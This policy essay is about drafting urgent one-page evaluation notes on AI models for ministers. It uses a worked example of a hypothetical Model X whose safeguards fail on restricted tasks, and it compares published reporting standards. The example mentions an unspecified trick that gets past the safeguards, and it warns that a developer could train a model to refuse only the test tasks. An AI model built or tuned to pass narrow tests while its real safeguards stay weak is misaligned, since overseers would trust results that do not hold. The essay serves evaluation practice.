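> This note, written at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, updates Tuesday's note on Model X. The decision is whether to ask the developer, by 10 a.m. tomorrow, to delay the noon release. Model X has completed 20 of 100 restricted tasks in our tests, twice the rate that the developer's standard allows. There is about a 95% chance that the safeguards fall short, up from 75% yesterday. Our confidence has risen from low to moderate, but it is not high because one company wrote all 100 tasks. Yesterday's count was 3 of 20. Model X has since completed 17 of 80 new tasks, more than the 13 that we said would settle the question. Our estimate of the completion rate has moved from 15% to 20%, and the range has narrowed from 5–37% to 13–29%. We have found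 no error in yesterday's test. Two models already on sale completed four and six of the same 100 tasks. We don't know whether asking repeatedly would work more often. No disagreement remains among us. The trick that concerned one reviewer accounts for six of the 20 completed tasks, and blocking it would leave a rate of about 14%, probably still above the limit. We would change our view if a repair held up on 100 new tasks, which would take us a day to run. We will write again on Friday at 5 p.m., or sooner if the developer sends a repair. The policy team has identified three options. You could ask for a week's delay while the developer repairs the safeguards, which would cost it £14 million on its own figures. You could ask it to release the model only to customers it has vetted, but it has not yet estimated the cost. Or you could let the release go ahead and privately warn hospitals tonight,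 which costs little but leaves the safeguards as they are.

The estimate moved by only five percentage points, but the evaluators can now say that the safeguards fall short, which they couldn't say on Tuesday. The 95% is still not the chance of an attack, so the minister can't compare it directly with an action threshold.

The narrower interval also depends on the 80 tasks being new, since repeating the original 20 would have added much less evidence.

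### Existing standards and the one-page limit

STREAM has the most demanding requirements on interpretation of any published standard. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with comments from 23 outside experts, and five of its 28 criteria concern what the results mean. It requires developers to report disagreements, state which results would have changed their conclusion, connect that conclusion to the evidence, and predict how performance may improve over the next few months. They also have to disclose how long their staff had to consider the results before release. This disclosure is the most useful of the five in an urgent note, because a reader should weigh an interpretation made in an afternoon differently from one made over two weeks.

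The Canadian guidance covers more kinds of test in less detail. ISED asks evaluators for their purpose, their method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It also says what the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer should each see. For Model X, the public could see the count and the interval, while the developer would also need to know the trick. The evaluators should withhold the tasks, because the developer could otherwise train the model to refuse those 100 and little else.

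*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to solving the problem of length. Its website gathers about 102,000 published results and offers two views of the same records. A research view lists settings and missing information. A summary view, meant for officials and other non-specialists, gives three fixed lines on each benchmark: "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". All the policy specialists interviewed for the paper thought officials have so little time that they need clear takeaways. The interviewees' feedback was generally positive, but a systematic study of how well people use the cards is still to come.

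All three help readers judge a test, but none covers when a decision is due or what the options would cost, so a drafter has to add both.

| Item | STREAM | Canadian guidance | Evaluation Cards | Urgent note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending decision and deadline | No | Purpose and context only | "Intended for" only | Page |
| Finding and main caveat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Page |
| Interval | Yes | Yes | Comparisons ignore sampling error | Page |
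| What would change the conclusion | Yes | No | Link to any advance registration | Page |
| Time spent on interpretation | Yes | No | No | Page, one line |
| Disagreement among reviewers | Yes | No | Flags conflicting scores only | Page, if it could change the decision |
| Conflicts of interest | No | Yes | Shows who reported the score | Page, one line |
| Options and costs | No | No | No | Page, under their own heading |
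| Prompts, tools, settings and grading | Yes | Yes, except dangerous details | Research view | Annex |
| Sample tasks | Yes, with redactions | Only if safe | No | Annex |

A technical detail belongs in the note if leaving it out would change the reader's conclusion. Reed and colleagues give an example. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier model o1. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which each question had one correct choice. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A note reporting "no improvement" would have been wrong about the models' abilities, and the question format was the detail that could have alerted readers to the error.

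What a score is compared with matters just as much. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more. Wei worries that officials who see only a series of small increases, none of them alarming, will miss how large the total increase is.

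### Skipped caveats and false rigour

Busy readers will skip caveats whatever the format. Wei estimates that a policymaker may have about a minute for a one-page document. That is roughly 240 words at a typical reading speed, and Tuesday's note has nearly 300. But the decision, the finding, the probability and the confidence all come in the first 80 words, which take about 20 seconds to read. A minister who stops there will miss the dissent and the options, but won't believe that the model has failed its test. The opening has to include anything whose omission would make it misleading.

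The harder objection is that a fixed format makes hurried work look careful. A note with an interval and ten headings looks the same whether the analysis took six hours or six weeks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, because the standard covers only the reporting. ISED warns that rigid formats may encourage gaming. For example, a drafter who has to fill in a "disagreement" line every week will soon enter "none" without checking.

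The "basis" line in Tuesday's note is a partial remedy, since it states the hours worked and that nobody had read the full logs. Drafters should also be free to leave a heading visibly empty. Ghosh and colleagues state explicitly when information is missing, as in "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." If nobody had time to ask the reviewers for their separate views, the drafter should say so under "disagreement" rather than write "none", which would mean that someone had asked.
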